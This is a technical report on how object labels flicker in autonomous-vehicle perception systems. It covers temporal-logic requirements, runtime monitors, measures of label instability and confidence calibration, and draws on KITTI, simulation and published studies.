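| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\Box$ | always: in this frame and every later one |
| $\Diamond$ | eventually: in this frame or some later one |
| $\forall Id_1@x$ | for every object in the current frame; call it $Id_1$ and store the frame as $x$ |
| $\exists Id_2$ | there is an object in the current frame; call it $Id_2$ |
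| $C(Id)$ | the object's class as a number, with 0 for an object that has no class yet |
| $\tau-x$ | seconds since the stored frame |
| $\mathcal{F}-x$ | frames since the stored frame |
| $\wedge$, $\Rightarrow$ | "and", "if … then" |

The top line divides objects into those without a class and those with one. $\psi_1$ requires an object without a class to have one within a second and from then on. $\psi_2$ requires an object with a class to have the same class in every later frame where it appears. The stored frame makes this comparison possible because $C(Id_1)$ is the class in frame $x$ and $C(Id_3)$ is the class in the later frame.

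The formula is slightly stricter than the English sentence. Because $\psi_1$ contains $\exists Id_2$, an object that starts without a class must be present in every frame to the end of the recording. If it gets a class and then drives out of view, the formula is false. Replacing that part with $\Box\,\forall Id_2.(Id_2=Id_1 \Rightarrow C(Id_2)>0)$ fixes this by applying the condition only while the object is visible.

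Whether an object meets the requirement also depends on the number given to "unknown". If "unknown" counts as 0, a change from "pedestrian" to "unknown" breaks the requirement. If "unknown" is a catch-all class with its own number, an object that stays "unknown" throughout meets the requirement.

### A cyclist who becomes a pedestrian

Hekmatnejad and colleagues tested the formula on six camera frames from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. The frames are 0.04 seconds apart. A neural network supplied the labels and boxes, and the researchers assigned the track numbers by hand. Track 2 looks like this:

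| Frame | Label | Confidence | Left and right edges of the box (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cyclist | 0.75 | 479–690 |
| 1 | cyclist | 0.57 | 493–699 |
| 2 | pedestrian | 0.65 | 511–724 |
| 3 | cyclist | 0.59 | 493–705 |
| 4 | pedestrian | 0.80 | 551–658 |
| 5 | cyclist | 0.62 | 506–695 |

When $Id_1$ is track 2 and $x$ is frame 0, $\psi_2$ compares "cyclist" with "pedestrian" in frame 2 and is false, so the recording fails. The one-second limit does not affect the result, because every object has a class from the start and the recording lasts only 0.2 seconds.

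The relaxed version fails too. Any five successive frames contain at most one wrong label exactly when each wrong label is followed by four frames without one. If $W(Id)$ means that the label is wrong, STPL can express this as

$$\Box\,\forall Id_1@x.\big(W(Id_1)\Rightarrow\Box\,\forall Id_2.((Id_2=Id_1\wedge 1\le\mathcal{F}-x\le 4)\Rightarrow\neg W(Id_2))\big),$$

where $\neg$ means "not". Taking "cyclist" as correct, frames 2 and 4 are wrong and only two frames apart.

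Frame 4 may show a tracking error rather than a label error. Hekmatnejad and colleagues warn that some objects in this sequence are not tracked correctly. In frame 2 the box has nearly the same size and position as before, so the label really did change. In frame 4 the box is half as wide and closely matches a second box from frame 3. That second box lay inside the cyclist's box, was labelled "pedestrian" and had a different track number. The detector had probably found the same person twice, and track 2 moved to the other box. Without frame 4, the sequence would pass the relaxed version.

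Track 3 has the opposite problem. It passes because its label is "pedestrian" whenever it appears, but its box jumps about 370 pixels to the left between frames 2 and 3 because the track number moved to a different detection. A label requirement that relies on track numbers therefore also needs a check on the tracks.

### What a monitor can check without ground truth

Ground truth is a record of what each object really was, usually made by human annotators. The strict requirement does not need it, because a monitor only has to compare the system's outputs with each other. The relaxed requirement does need it, because "properly classified" means that the label is right.

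STPL can express other checks of this kind. A confident detection should not vanish in the middle of the image unless something has blocked the view, and a box around a detected object should contain at least one lidar point. Engineers could add a check for objects labelled "vehicle" that move across a lane at walking pace. Such checks reveal contradictions, but they can miss a wrong label that is consistent with the rest of the output.

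Hekmatnejad and colleagues ran the check for vanishing objects on KITTI's own annotations and found inconsistent "largely occluded" marks in 17 of 21 recordings. In one recording of 390 frames, the software took less than two seconds to find three with such marks. Reference data can therefore contain errors that a consistency check will catch.

They also describe how to match objects without track numbers, by pairing those whose boxes overlap and whose classes agree. To test for label changes, engineers would have to drop the class condition, or the monitor would never match an object across frames in which its label changed.

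### What monitoring costs

Checking an arbitrary STPL formula is PSPACE-hard, which means that no known method is fast in the worst case. The cost is manageable for a restricted family of formulas that includes the one-second requirement. For formulas in this family without spatial terms, Hekmatnejad and colleagues give an upper bound on the running time proportional to

$$S^{k}\times V\times L\times N^2,$$

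where $S$ is the largest number of objects in a frame, $k$ the number of object variables in use together, $V$ the number of stored time variables, $L$ the length of the formula and $N$ the number of frames. With 20 objects, two object variables give 400 combinations and three give 8,000. A recording twice as long can take four times as long to check.

A monitor in a moving vehicle must process data as fast as the sensors produce it. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for this that uses Spatio-Temporal Quality Logic (STQL), another extension of TQTL that can describe objects' bounding boxes. The tool stores only as many past and future frames as the formula needs, so its memory use stays bounded.

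They tested it in a driving simulator with two checks. A confident detection away from the edges of the image had to be present in the previous frame too, and at least 30% of each box had to overlap the same object's previous box. Each check took about 7 microseconds per frame with two objects in view and about 0.6 milliseconds with ten, which is under 1% of the time between frames at 10 Hz. But going from five objects to ten multiplied the time by roughly 30 to 40, so these figures are little help in estimating the time for a street with 50 objects.

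Neither check concerns the label, but the overlap check could still help separate label errors from tracking errors. It would catch the jump in track 3 of the KITTI example. It would miss the switch in track 2, because the narrow box lies entirely inside the earlier one and the overlap is 100%. Dividing the overlap by the total area the two boxes cover gives about 43%, so a 50% threshold on that measure would catch the switch.

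The one-second requirement needs rewriting for use in a vehicle, because a monitor cannot check whether an object will keep its class in all future frames. It can compare each object's class with its class in the previous frame, and raise an alarm if an object has gone a full second without a class. These checks need only stored frames, so the alarm comes as soon as the requirement fails. If an object is missing from a frame, the monitor must use an earlier frame for the comparison, or it will miss a label change during the gap.

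### Repairing the requirement

A system can meet the one-second requirement with a label that is consistently wrong, such as "vehicle" for a pedestrian. It can also fail the requirement by making a justified correction, such as changing "vehicle" to "pedestrian" after half a second. A developer could therefore pass the test by making the system keep its first label, which would make the vehicle more dangerous.

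Both faults disappear if the requirement is for labels to be correct after a deadline instead of stable from the start. The system may change a label freely within the time budget. After that, the label must belong to the correct response group in every frame. This also makes the label's response group stable, because it can change only when the object's correct group changes.

When the object itself changes, as when a cyclist dismounts, the clock should restart with a new budget based on the vehicle's current speed and distance. One way to write the repaired requirement is

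$$\Box\,\forall r.\big(A(r)\ge B(r)\Rightarrow\exists d.(M(r,d)\wedge G(d)=G^{*}(r))\big).$$

Here $r$ is an object in the ground truth and $d$ is a detection by the system. $A(r)$ is the time since the system first detected the object or since its true response group last changed, whichever is more recent, and $B(r)$ is the budget at that moment. $M(r,d)$ means the boxes of $r$ and $d$ match. $G(d)$ is the response group of the system's label and $G^{*}(r)$ is the true one. Basic STPL does not include these functions, but the published software accepts user-defined functions, and the logic allows ground truth and system output in the same data.

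The formula identifies objects by ground truth, so a system cannot pass by breaking a track and starting a new one with a different label. It also counts a missed detection after the deadline as a failure. The invented cases below compare the two requirements, with a budget of 1.9 seconds from first detection.

| Case | One-second requirement | Repaired requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian labelled "vehicle" throughout | pass | fail |
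| Pedestrian labelled "vehicle" for 0.5 s, then "pedestrian" | fail | pass |
| Truck whose label alternates between "truck" and "car" | fail | pass, if both are in one response group |
| Cyclist dismounts and the label follows 0.4 s later | fail | pass, if the new budget is at least 0.4 s |
| Pedestrian labelled correctly, except for one frame of "vehicle" after 3 s | fail | fail |

The last case may be too strict for a learned classifier. If tracing shows that a single wrong frame does not change the vehicle's behaviour, engineers can apply the four-of-five rule after the deadline.

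The repair makes the test depend on ground truth, so it works on annotated recordings and in simulation but not in a vehicle on the road. A monitor in the vehicle can still use the consistency checks, provided that engineers do not treat every label change as a fault. The repair also doesn't give the vehicle more time to stop. If a cyclist dismounts 25 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, the budget is negative even with braking at 7 m/s², so the vehicle can stop in time only if it began to slow down before the label changed.

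## Measuring label instability

Under the repaired requirement, each object passes or fails. Engineers also need to know how often labels change, how long errors last and under what conditions they occur, so they can compare software versions and look for causes. The usual accuracy figures do not include this information.

### Why accuracy figures do not show flicker

Frame accuracy is the share of frames in which an object's label is right. Average precision, the standard score for object detectors, combines two quantities. Precision $p$ is the share of the system's detections that are correct, and recall $r$ is the share of real objects that the system finds. Accepting less confident detections usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall:

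$$AP = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr.$$

Neither figure depends on the order of the frames, so shuffling a recording can split one long error into many short ones without changing either figure. A wrong label does lower average precision, because a pedestrian labelled "vehicle" counts as a missed pedestrian and a false vehicle. But a hundred such frames lower it by the same amount whether they are scattered or consecutive.

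*Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Tung, Goel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two images taken 0.03 seconds apart. A detector found three of the four people in each image, but missed a woman in one and a man in the other. Its accuracy was 75% on both images, so comparing accuracy would not reveal this inconsistency.

### Five measures

The measures below follow a reference track, which records one real object's position and true class over time. Let $\ell_i(t)$ be the system's label for object $i$ in frame $t$, $T_i$ the number of frames in which the system detects the object, and $D_i$ the track's duration in seconds. The number of label changes per track-second is

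$$F = \frac{\sum_i \sum_{t=2}^{T_i} \mathbf{1}[\ell_i(t)\neq \ell_i(t-1)]}{\sum_i D_i},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. After a missed detection, the comparison uses the last label before the gap. A cyclist who dismounts adds a justified change, so engineers should compute the same rate for the reference labels and report the two together. They can also count changes between response groups instead of classes, which leaves out harmless switches.

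The share of time unknown is

$$U = \frac{\sum_i \sum_{t} \mathbf{1}[\ell_i(t)=\text{unknown}]}{\sum_i T_i}.$$

A developer could lower $U$ by suppressing detections of uncertain objects, so the share of frames with no detection should be reported with it. If the software records why it gave the label "unknown", each reason should have its own figure.

The time to the first stable label shows whether the system meets its time budget. Let $g_i(t)$ be 1 if the label is in the correct response group and 0 if it is wrong, unknown or missing. For this measure, $t$ counts every frame from first detection, including those in which the system misses the object. With frames $\tau$ seconds apart and a label that counts as stable after $k$ correct frames in a row,

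$$S_i = \tau\,\big(\min\{n : g_i(n)=\dots=g_i(n+k-1)=1\}-1\big).$$

$S_i$ is the time when the stable period begins. A planner that waits for $k$ matching labels can use the label only $k-1$ frames later. Some objects never get a stable label and so have no $S_i$. Engineers should count these objects as exceeding the budget, because leaving them out of an average would hide the worst cases.

A label can settle and then fail again. The longest wrong run covers this:

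$$R_i = \tau\,\max\{m : g_i = 0 \text{ in } m \text{ successive frames}\}.$$

A run of wrong labels continues when one wrong label replaces another. In the Tempe crash, the label changed many times, but the wrong run lasted the full 5.6 seconds from first detection to impact. For a planner that needs $k$ correct labels in a row, engineers can also measure the longest unsettled run, which is the longest stretch of frames in which the last $k$ labels were not all correct. This measure includes the recovery time after an error.

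Finally, a transition matrix shows which labels replace each other. If $N_{ab}$ is the number of times label $b$ directly follows label $a$, then

$$P_{ab} = \frac{N_{ab}}{\sum_c N_{ac}}$$

is the share of frames labelled $a$ whose next label is $b$. The diagonal entry $P_{aa}$ shows how persistent label $a$ is. If the next label depends only on the present one, label $a$ lasts $1/(1-P_{aa})$ frames on average. Each true class needs its own matrix, because a change from "vehicle" to "pedestrian" corrects the label of a pedestrian but spoils the label of a car.

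### Two detectors with 90% accuracy

In this invented example, two detectors track the same pedestrian for 1,000 frames at 10 Hz. Both label her "pedestrian" in about 900 frames and "vehicle" in the rest. The first has an independent 10% chance of mislabeling her in each frame. The second mislabels her in ten separate bursts of ten frames.

With scattered errors, two neighbouring labels differ when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability $2\times0.9\times0.1=0.18$ and gives about 180 changes over 999 pairs of frames. A run of at least five wrong frames starts with a correct frame followed by five wrong ones, which has probability $0.9\times0.1^5$, or nine in a million. About one recording in 110 would contain such a run. The detector with bursts changes its label twice per burst, or 20 times in all, and has ten runs of at least five wrong frames.

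| Measure | Scattered errors | Bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Frame accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Label changes per track-second | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Expected wrong runs of five frames or more | 0.009 | 10 |
| Longest wrong run | usually 2 or 3 frames | 10 frames |
| Chance that "vehicle" follows "vehicle" | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Frames in which the last five labels were all correct | 59% | 86% |
| Longest unsettled run ($k=5$) | typically about 1.9 s | 1.4 s |

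Which detector is more dangerous depends on what the planner does when a label changes. Suppose the planner discards the pedestrian's earlier positions at every change, as Uber's software did, and needs five frames to predict a path. With scattered errors, it has a prediction based on the correct label in only 59% of frames. It may go without one for 1.9 seconds, which is the whole time budget in the earlier example with gentle braking. Bursts are less harmful to this planner, although in each burst it still predicts the pedestrian's path as if they were a vehicle for six frames.

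A different planner might keep the positions and accept a new label only after five matching frames. Scattered errors would almost never affect it. But each burst would make it treat the pedestrian as a vehicle for one second, from the fifth wrong frame until the fifth correct one. A car at 20 m/s travels 20 metres in that time. A developer who chose the detector with fewer label changes would pick the more dangerous one for this planner.

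In the Lyft data, a majority vote over five frames corrected very few errors, which suggests that real errors are closer to bursts. In the invented example, such a vote would reduce the scattered errors from 10% of frames to about 0.9%, but it would only delay each burst by two frames.

Engineers should compare rates of label change only between recordings with the same frame rate, because the effect of frame rate depends on what causes the errors. If errors are independent from frame to frame, raising the frame rate from 10 Hz to 20 Hz doubles the number of label changes per second. But if a passing truck hides a pedestrian and causes a burst of errors, the higher frame rate adds no changes.

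### Flicker measures in published studies

An early measure came from semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects. Pfeuffer and Dietmayer (2019), in *Separable Convolutional LSTMs for Faster Video Segmentation*, wanted to know whether networks with a memory of earlier frames flicker less. Their simpler measure compares each pixel's class with its class in the previous frame. In essence, for images $h$ pixels high and $w$ pixels wide, it is

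$$\text{mFIP} = \frac{1}{h\,w}\sum_{t}\#\{\text{pixels whose class differs between frames } t-1 \text{ and } t\}.$$

Counting the pixels whose label changes between frames needs no ground truth, but the count includes pixels that change because something moved. Pfeuffer and Dietmayer assumed that movement adds about the same amount for every network. Their other measure, mFP, removes this effect by marking the pixels where the output differs from the ground truth, then comparing those error maps between frames.

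Some of the same network designs ranked differently under the two measures. Pfeuffer and Dietmayer built three networks with memory and, for each, three variants that need less computation. On real street scenes, measured with mFIP, the depthwise separable variant of each network flickered less than the original, with about 60 changed pixels per thousand instead of 63 to 64. On synthetic scenes with full ground truth, measured with mFP, it flickered slightly more than the original each time. Because the scenes also differ, this does not prove that mFIP is misleading, but it is a reason to confirm any improvement in mFIP against ground truth. Pfeuffer and Dietmayer also warn that a network giving every pixel the same class would have an mFIP of zero.

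Tung and colleagues measure consistency for whole objects. For two images, let $n$ be the number of real objects that appear in both, and $m$ the number of these that the detector finds in one image but misses in the other. The consistency of the pair is

$$C = 1-\frac{m}{n}.$$

If two objects appear in both images and the detector loses one of them, consistency is $1-1/2=0.5$. The score for a video is the average over all pairs of neighbouring frames.

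Four widely used detectors had consistency scores between 83.2% and 97.1% on 11 videos from the MOT Challenge, a public benchmark for tracking. At 30 frames a second, even the best score means that each object appears or vanishes in the output nearly once a second on average.

The measure covers missed detections, not labels, but engineers can adapt it by replacing "found" with "correctly labelled". The invented detector with scattered errors would then score about 82%, and the one with bursts about 98%. The detector with bursts would therefore rank higher regardless of which planner is used. A detector that finds nothing in any frame would score 100%, which is the same weakness mFIP has. In one of the paper's experiments, brightening the images raised consistency by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points but lowered accuracy for three of the four detectors.

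The clearest published count of label changes over time comes from surgery. In *Spatiotemporal Recognition of Abdominal Wall Layers During Optical Trocar Entry*, Athreya, Melehy and colleagues (2026) studied video from an instrument that surgeons push through the abdominal wall. They divided the circular view into 28 sectors, and their software assigned one of nine tissues to each sector about six times a second in most recordings. They counted label changes per sector-minute, which is $F$ with sectors in place of tracks and minutes in place of seconds.

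They also measured how accurately the software identified when a sector first showed the peritoneum (the inner lining of the abdomen) or anything deeper. The results below are averages over five test groups drawn from 71 recordings.

| Processing | Label changes per sector-minute | Arrivals missed | Arrivals reported too early | Median timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each frame on its own | 66.2 | 1.2% | 82.8% | 15.6 s |
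| Full method | 19.5 | 5.4% | 44.3% | 2.5 s |
| Strictest smoothing | 6.1 | 15.8% | 22.5% | 0.7 s |

The strictest smoothing prevented a sector's label from returning to a shallower tissue. It removed nine-tenths of the label changes and gave the best timing, but it missed about one arrival in six. Frame accuracy hardly reflected these effects, rising only from 60% without smoothing to 62% with the strictest version.

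The miss rate without smoothing is low partly because Athreya and colleagues counted an arrival from the first frame with a deep-tissue label, and a flickering classifier is almost certain to produce one such frame by chance. For the same reason, it reports most arrivals too early. $S_i$ above therefore requires $k$ correct frames in a row.

The clinicians' annotations changed 5.9 times per sector-minute, close to the rate under the strictest smoothing. But the clinicians annotated only selected frames, so this figure is a lower bound, and the match does not show that the smoothed labels are correct. The full method also uses all the later frames of a recording, which a surgeon or a vehicle would not have in real time.

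### Checks on recordings without ground truth

A fleet records far more driving than people can annotate. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) proposes short programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and return a severity score, where zero means no alarm. One program checks for flicker, where an object vanishes from a video and then returns. Another counts the lidar boxes that overlap no camera box.

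They also define consistency assertions, which link an identifier to attributes that should not vary. In television news, for example, a presenter's estimated hair colour should stay the same within a scene. For a perception system, the identifier would be the track number and the attribute the class, so the check would raise an alarm whenever a track changes class. These checks resemble the temporal-logic monitors described earlier, but engineers write them as ordinary code.

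The same idea applies when a changing output contradicts domain knowledge. Kang and colleagues learned from medical researchers that networks that classify electrocardiograms can switch rapidly between detecting and not detecting atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal for that diagnosis, so a network whose output changes within a few seconds must be wrong at least part of the time.

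Across four applications, including driving, between 88% and 100% of the alarms were real errors, and each check took at most 60 lines of code. The model was highly confident in many of these errors, so a monitor that flags only low confidence would have missed them. This matters for label changes because the scores in the Lyft data did little to predict them.

These percentages describe only the alarms and leave out errors that raised none. For example, a pedestrian labelled "vehicle" in every frame passes a consistency check. The number of alarms per hour of driving can show that a software update made labels less stable, or help identify the recordings most worth annotating, but it cannot replace the measures that use reference tracks.

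### A test procedure

Two teams can apply the same formulas to the same recording and get different results if they pair the system's objects with the real ones differently. *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (Hoss, 2023) lists the choices a test report should state. The checklist is for counting correct, false and missed detections, but most of it also applies to label changes.

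The test begins with reference tracks, in which annotators or a better sensor system record each object's position, true class and identity throughout the recording. Annotators need written rules for awkward cases, such as a person pushing a bicycle. If the reference comes from a drone, it will include people the vehicle's sensors could not have detected, and testers must state in the report whether missing them counts as an error. Hoss recommends publishing statistics on the reference's accuracy. It is worth checking the reference for consistency first, since one annotation mistake can look like two label changes.

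Next, engineers align the two records in time by interpolating the reference positions to the times of the system's outputs. They should use the time the planner received each output, not the time of the sensor reading. Otherwise, a label that took 0.3 seconds to compute will appear to have arrived without delay.

They then match detections to real objects in each frame. A common rule allows a match if the centres of the two boxes are less than a set distance apart, such as 2 metres. This can fail for a long truck if the system detects only its rear, because the centre of the detected part is far from the centre of the truck. A matching algorithm then pairs each detection with at most one real object so that the total distance is as small as possible.

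The most important rule for measuring label changes is to match objects by position and ignore their class. Hoss notes that some evaluations, including a well-known public driving benchmark, never match objects of different classes. These evaluations count a pedestrian labelled "vehicle" as one missed pedestrian and one false vehicle, with no link between them. Such a test would record label flicker as a series of missed detections and find no label changes.

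Engineers should also count label changes along the reference tracks instead of the system's own tracks. In the system's log, a track that jumps to another object looks like a label change, while a real label change can disappear if the tracker starts a new track. Engineers can compare two successive detections of each real object as follows.

| System's track number | System's label | Result |
|---|---|---|
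| same | same | stable |
| same | different | label change |
| different | same | track change |
| different | different | label change and track change |

The last row needs its own count because the label change may have broken the track. If a tracker does not join detections of different classes, many label changes will fall into this row, and even a planner designed to keep an object's history may lose it. Engineers should report missed detections separately. Hoss points out that at a high frame rate, a single missed frame may not matter to the driving task, so the report should state how long a gap must last to count as a missed detection.

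Engineers should then break down the results by distance, true class and light, because an overall rate can hide a problem. In a hypothetical fleet, labels change 0.2 times per track-second overall. If 90% of the track time is in daylight, where the rate is 0.05, the rate in darkness is 1.55, about thirty times as high. Parked cars can also hide a problem, because they account for much of the track time and their labels may be steady. A track passes through several distance bands, so engineers should divide its seconds among the bands and count each label change in the band where it happened.

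Averages are not enough even within one of these groups. The requirement concerns individual objects, so the report should give the share of tracks whose $S_i$ exceeds the time budget and list the longest wrong runs. (The amount of data needed to support a claim about rare failures is a matter for the safety case.)

### What makes outputs less stable

The experiments below mostly measure whether a detector finds an object or how confident it is, and do not count changes between classes. They still indicate which conditions a flicker test should include, because when confidence fluctuates, an object can disappear from the output or another class can score higher than the correct one.

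Blur is one cause of label instability. Tung and colleagues applied simple image corrections to their videos and ran the detectors again. Sharpening raised consistency for all four detectors, by 1.1 to 3.6 percentage points. Sharpening combined with image compression raised it by 1.3 to 5.1 points, and accuracy rose too. A filter against sensor noise did not improve consistency, which suggests that blur mattered more than noise in these videos.

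Flashing lights can make a detector's confidence rise and fall while the object stays still. Feldman, Shams and colleagues examined cars with active emergency flashers, using four detectors, 14 light patterns and cameras from five commercial driver-assistance products. The flashes changed the colours of the car in the image. Confidence fluctuated with every camera and every detector, and sometimes fell below a reasonable detection threshold. The effect was stronger in the dark and at certain distances, and also depended on the flash pattern and the camera's exposure settings.

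Object trackers did not make up for the lost detections. The researchers then built a countermeasure that recognises flashing lights and adds detectors trained on images of active flashers. The countermeasure improved the detection score by 0.21 and narrowed the range of fluctuation by 0.19 for three of the detectors.

Feldman and colleagues began the work because of 16 crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. They say they do not know whether the vehicles' flashing lights caused those crashes. They had no access to Tesla's detectors or cameras, and the Teslas also had other sensors.

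Fog, darkness and partial occlusion delay recognition and can reverse it. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph, ran five detectors on the same images and averaged their confidence that the sign was there. The car's stopping distance, 25.55 metres, set the time limit for recognition. The average had to reach 0.75 before the car came that close to the sign and stay above that level afterwards.

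The tests covered 972 combinations of weather, light and occlusion, followed by 1,056 harsher ones. Among the weather and light settings, fog and a low sun had the greatest effect. Occlusion alone could cause a failure. On a clear day, with a parked ambulance covering part of the sign, the average confidence was near zero at the stopping distance and passed 0.75 only within 13.55 metres. On a rainy night with the same ambulance, the average confidence rose to 0.68, dropped to 0.55 three metres later and then recovered.

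Two runs with a real car produced similar failures when a person stood partly in front of the sign. At about 10 mph, confidence was high from 28 metres, then fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres and recovered by 7 metres. The driver slowed to around 5 mph during the approach, so the drop lasted roughly 0.7 to 1.3 seconds. Because the low-confidence frames were consecutive, a vote over five frames at 10 Hz would not have removed the drop.

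At 25 mph, none of the detectors recognised the sign before the car came within its stopping distance of 19 metres. Their confidence values were all close to zero, so they differed very little. Disagreement between detectors is therefore a poor warning when all of them fail together.

Vassilev and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate failures, so the cases do not show how often failures occur. The simulator also simplifies weather and omits motion blur, which Tung's results suggest is important. The study covers only stop signs, which do not move or change shape as pedestrians do. Its results are useful for choosing which conditions to test, but not for estimating how often a vehicle's labels will change in them.

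## Estimating confidence in a tracked object's label

A moving vehicle has no ground truth to compare its labels with, so its software has to estimate how likely the current label is to be right, using the same outputs that may be wrong. A planner can then treat a doubtful label differently from a reliable one, and a developer can use the estimate in a safety case if it is shown to be accurate. Estimation starts with a single frame, but most of the difficulty comes from combining frames.

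### Why a score is not a probability

A softmax score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean the label has a 90% chance of being right. Training pushes the score of the correct class towards one. A large network can keep raising its scores on the training examples after its accuracy on new images has stopped improving, which makes it overconfident. Henne, Gansloser and colleagues link this overconfidence to deeper networks, more filters and batch normalisation, a common training technique, in *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), neural object detectors are miscalibrated on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

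To measure calibration, engineers sort detections into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that turned out correct. The usual summary for detectors is the detection expected calibration error:

$$\text{D-ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar s_b-\pi_b\big|.$$

Here $n_b$ of the $n$ detections are in group $b$, $\bar s_b$ is their average confidence, and $\pi_b$ is the share of them that are correct. An invented example with 1,000 detections shows the calculation.

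| Average confidence | Detections | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.45 | 200 | 0.45 | 0 |

The error is $0.5\times0.07+0.3\times0.10=0.065$. If the detector also outputs 9,000 detections with a confidence of 0.01, of which 1% are correct, their confidence matches their accuracy. The error therefore falls to 0.0065, although the confident detections are as miscalibrated as before. The calibration review lists this effect of many low-confidence detections as a drawback of the measure, and adds that a missed object has no confidence score. For similar reasons, *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024) finds such measures unsuitable for choosing a detector's confidence threshold.

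The measure also mixes errors of existence, position and class. To assess confidence in a label, it makes more sense to use only detections that match a real object by position, and to count a label as correct if it belongs to the right response group. The results then need to be split by class and distance, because overconfidence on distant pedestrians can cancel out underconfidence on nearby cars. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) averages the error over classes so that common classes do not dominate. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) describes earlier work that also grouped detections by the position and size of the box.

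### Correcting the scores

Temperature scaling, the simplest correction, divides the network's raw outputs by a number $T$ before the softmax:

$$c_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Engineers choose $T$ using annotated data that the network did not train on. Raw outputs of 4, 2 and 0 give scores of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 without scaling, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 with $T=2$. Dividing all outputs by the same number preserves their order, so temperature scaling does not change any label. A flickering label will still flicker, though the scaled scores can show that it deserves little confidence.

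Two other corrections adjust the final confidence. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from stated confidence to observed frequency, and isotonic regression fits a curve that can take any shape as long as it never falls. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), correcting confidence after training greatly reduced calibration error for every detector and dataset tested, and isotonic regression did better than Platt scaling.

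These corrections hold only for data like the data used to fit them. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) used two detectors' scores to estimate whether a region of the image was free. Platt scaling cut the calibration error from 0.99 to 0.002 for regions of one size, but the same correction did about as badly as none on regions of other sizes. Weather can have a similar effect, because a correction fitted in sunshine applies the same $T$ in snow.

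Beemelmanns and colleagues try to make the correction depend on the input. Their detector represents each candidate object as a list of 256 numbers. They model how these lists are distributed for correctly detected objects in the training data, then raise or lower the temperature within fixed limits according to how typical a new object's list is. They report that this calibrates a camera detector and a lidar detector better than standard corrections do, on both familiar and shifted data. The method still depends on the network representing unfamiliar objects differently from familiar ones, which is an open problem in novelty detection.

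### What ensembles, dropout and evidential networks add

An ensemble can help distinguish an ambiguous object from one the network has learned too little about, which a single score cannot do. An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same data from different random starting points. If every network gives pedestrian and bicycle 0.5 each, the average is 0.5 and the object probably looks like both. If half the networks give pedestrian 0.95 and half give it 0.05, the average is also 0.5, but the networks disagree, which suggests that the training data was not enough to determine the label.

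Dropout sampling gets a similar effect from one network. The software runs the network several times on the same frame, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and compares the outputs. Both methods need several passes per frame. *ELLIPSE* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, describes the resulting delay as too long for robots that must respond in real time.

With an ensemble of detectors, the software must also decide which boxes from different networks belong to the same object. The microscopy study divides the summed confidence by the total number of networks in the ensemble. If two of five networks each find an object with confidence 0.9, the result is 0.36, whereas keeping the most confident output would give 0.9.

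Disagreement between networks is not a probability of error. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) tested this outside perception, on networks that predict the results of simulated bumper-beam crashes. If errors follow a normal distribution, a band of two standard deviations around the prediction should contain about 95% of true values. The band from an ensemble of ten networks contained 42.2%. Dropout sampling reached 100%, but its bands were almost twice as wide and its average error was 4.5%, against 2.9% for the ensemble. One small benchmark with two design variables can't settle which method is better, but it shows that an ensemble's spread can be far too narrow. Networks can also fail together, as Vassilev's five detectors did when none recognised a partly hidden stop sign.

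An evidential network needs only one pass. It outputs an amount of evidence for each class, $e$, and against it, $\hat e$. Barbarit--Gaboriau, Laghmara and colleagues (2026), in *Ev-YOLO*, convert these into belief $b$, disbelief $d$, uncertainty $u$ and a probability $p$:

$$b=\frac{e}{e+\hat e+2},\quad d=\frac{\hat e}{e+\hat e+2},\quad u=\frac{2}{e+\hat e+2},\quad p=\frac{e+1}{e+\hat e+2}.$$

If the network has no evidence either way, $p$ is 0.5 and $u$ is 1. With 9 units of evidence for and 9 against, $p$ is still 0.5 but $u$ is only 0.1. In principle, the network's outputs therefore distinguish conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence.

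A small standard detector and an evidential version of it were trained on KITTI, then tested on cars and pedestrians in KITTI and two other driving datasets. One of these, MUSES, includes scenes in severe weather.

| | KITTI | MUSES | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision, standard | 91.0% | 6.1% | 17.8% |
| Average precision, evidential | 86.3% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Calibration error, standard | 0.034 | 0.154 | 0.188 |
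| Calibration error, evidential | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues advise caution about the calibration figures, which look excellent. They did not recalibrate the standard detector, and their own tends towards underconfidence, which automatically lowers the error. The low average precision is another reason for doubt. A detector with 6.7% average precision on MUSES misses most objects or reports them among many false detections, so an error of 0.001 there may reflect little more than very low confidence in its many wrong detections.

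The method's evidence is much stronger for an object's position than for its label. A badly placed box had higher uncertainty than a well-placed one in 93 to 98% of comparisons, depending on the dataset and the measure, against 79 to 88% for the standard detector. The evidential uncertainty for the label was less robust, and it became less reliable when the researchers corrupted the images.

### A prediction set from one frame

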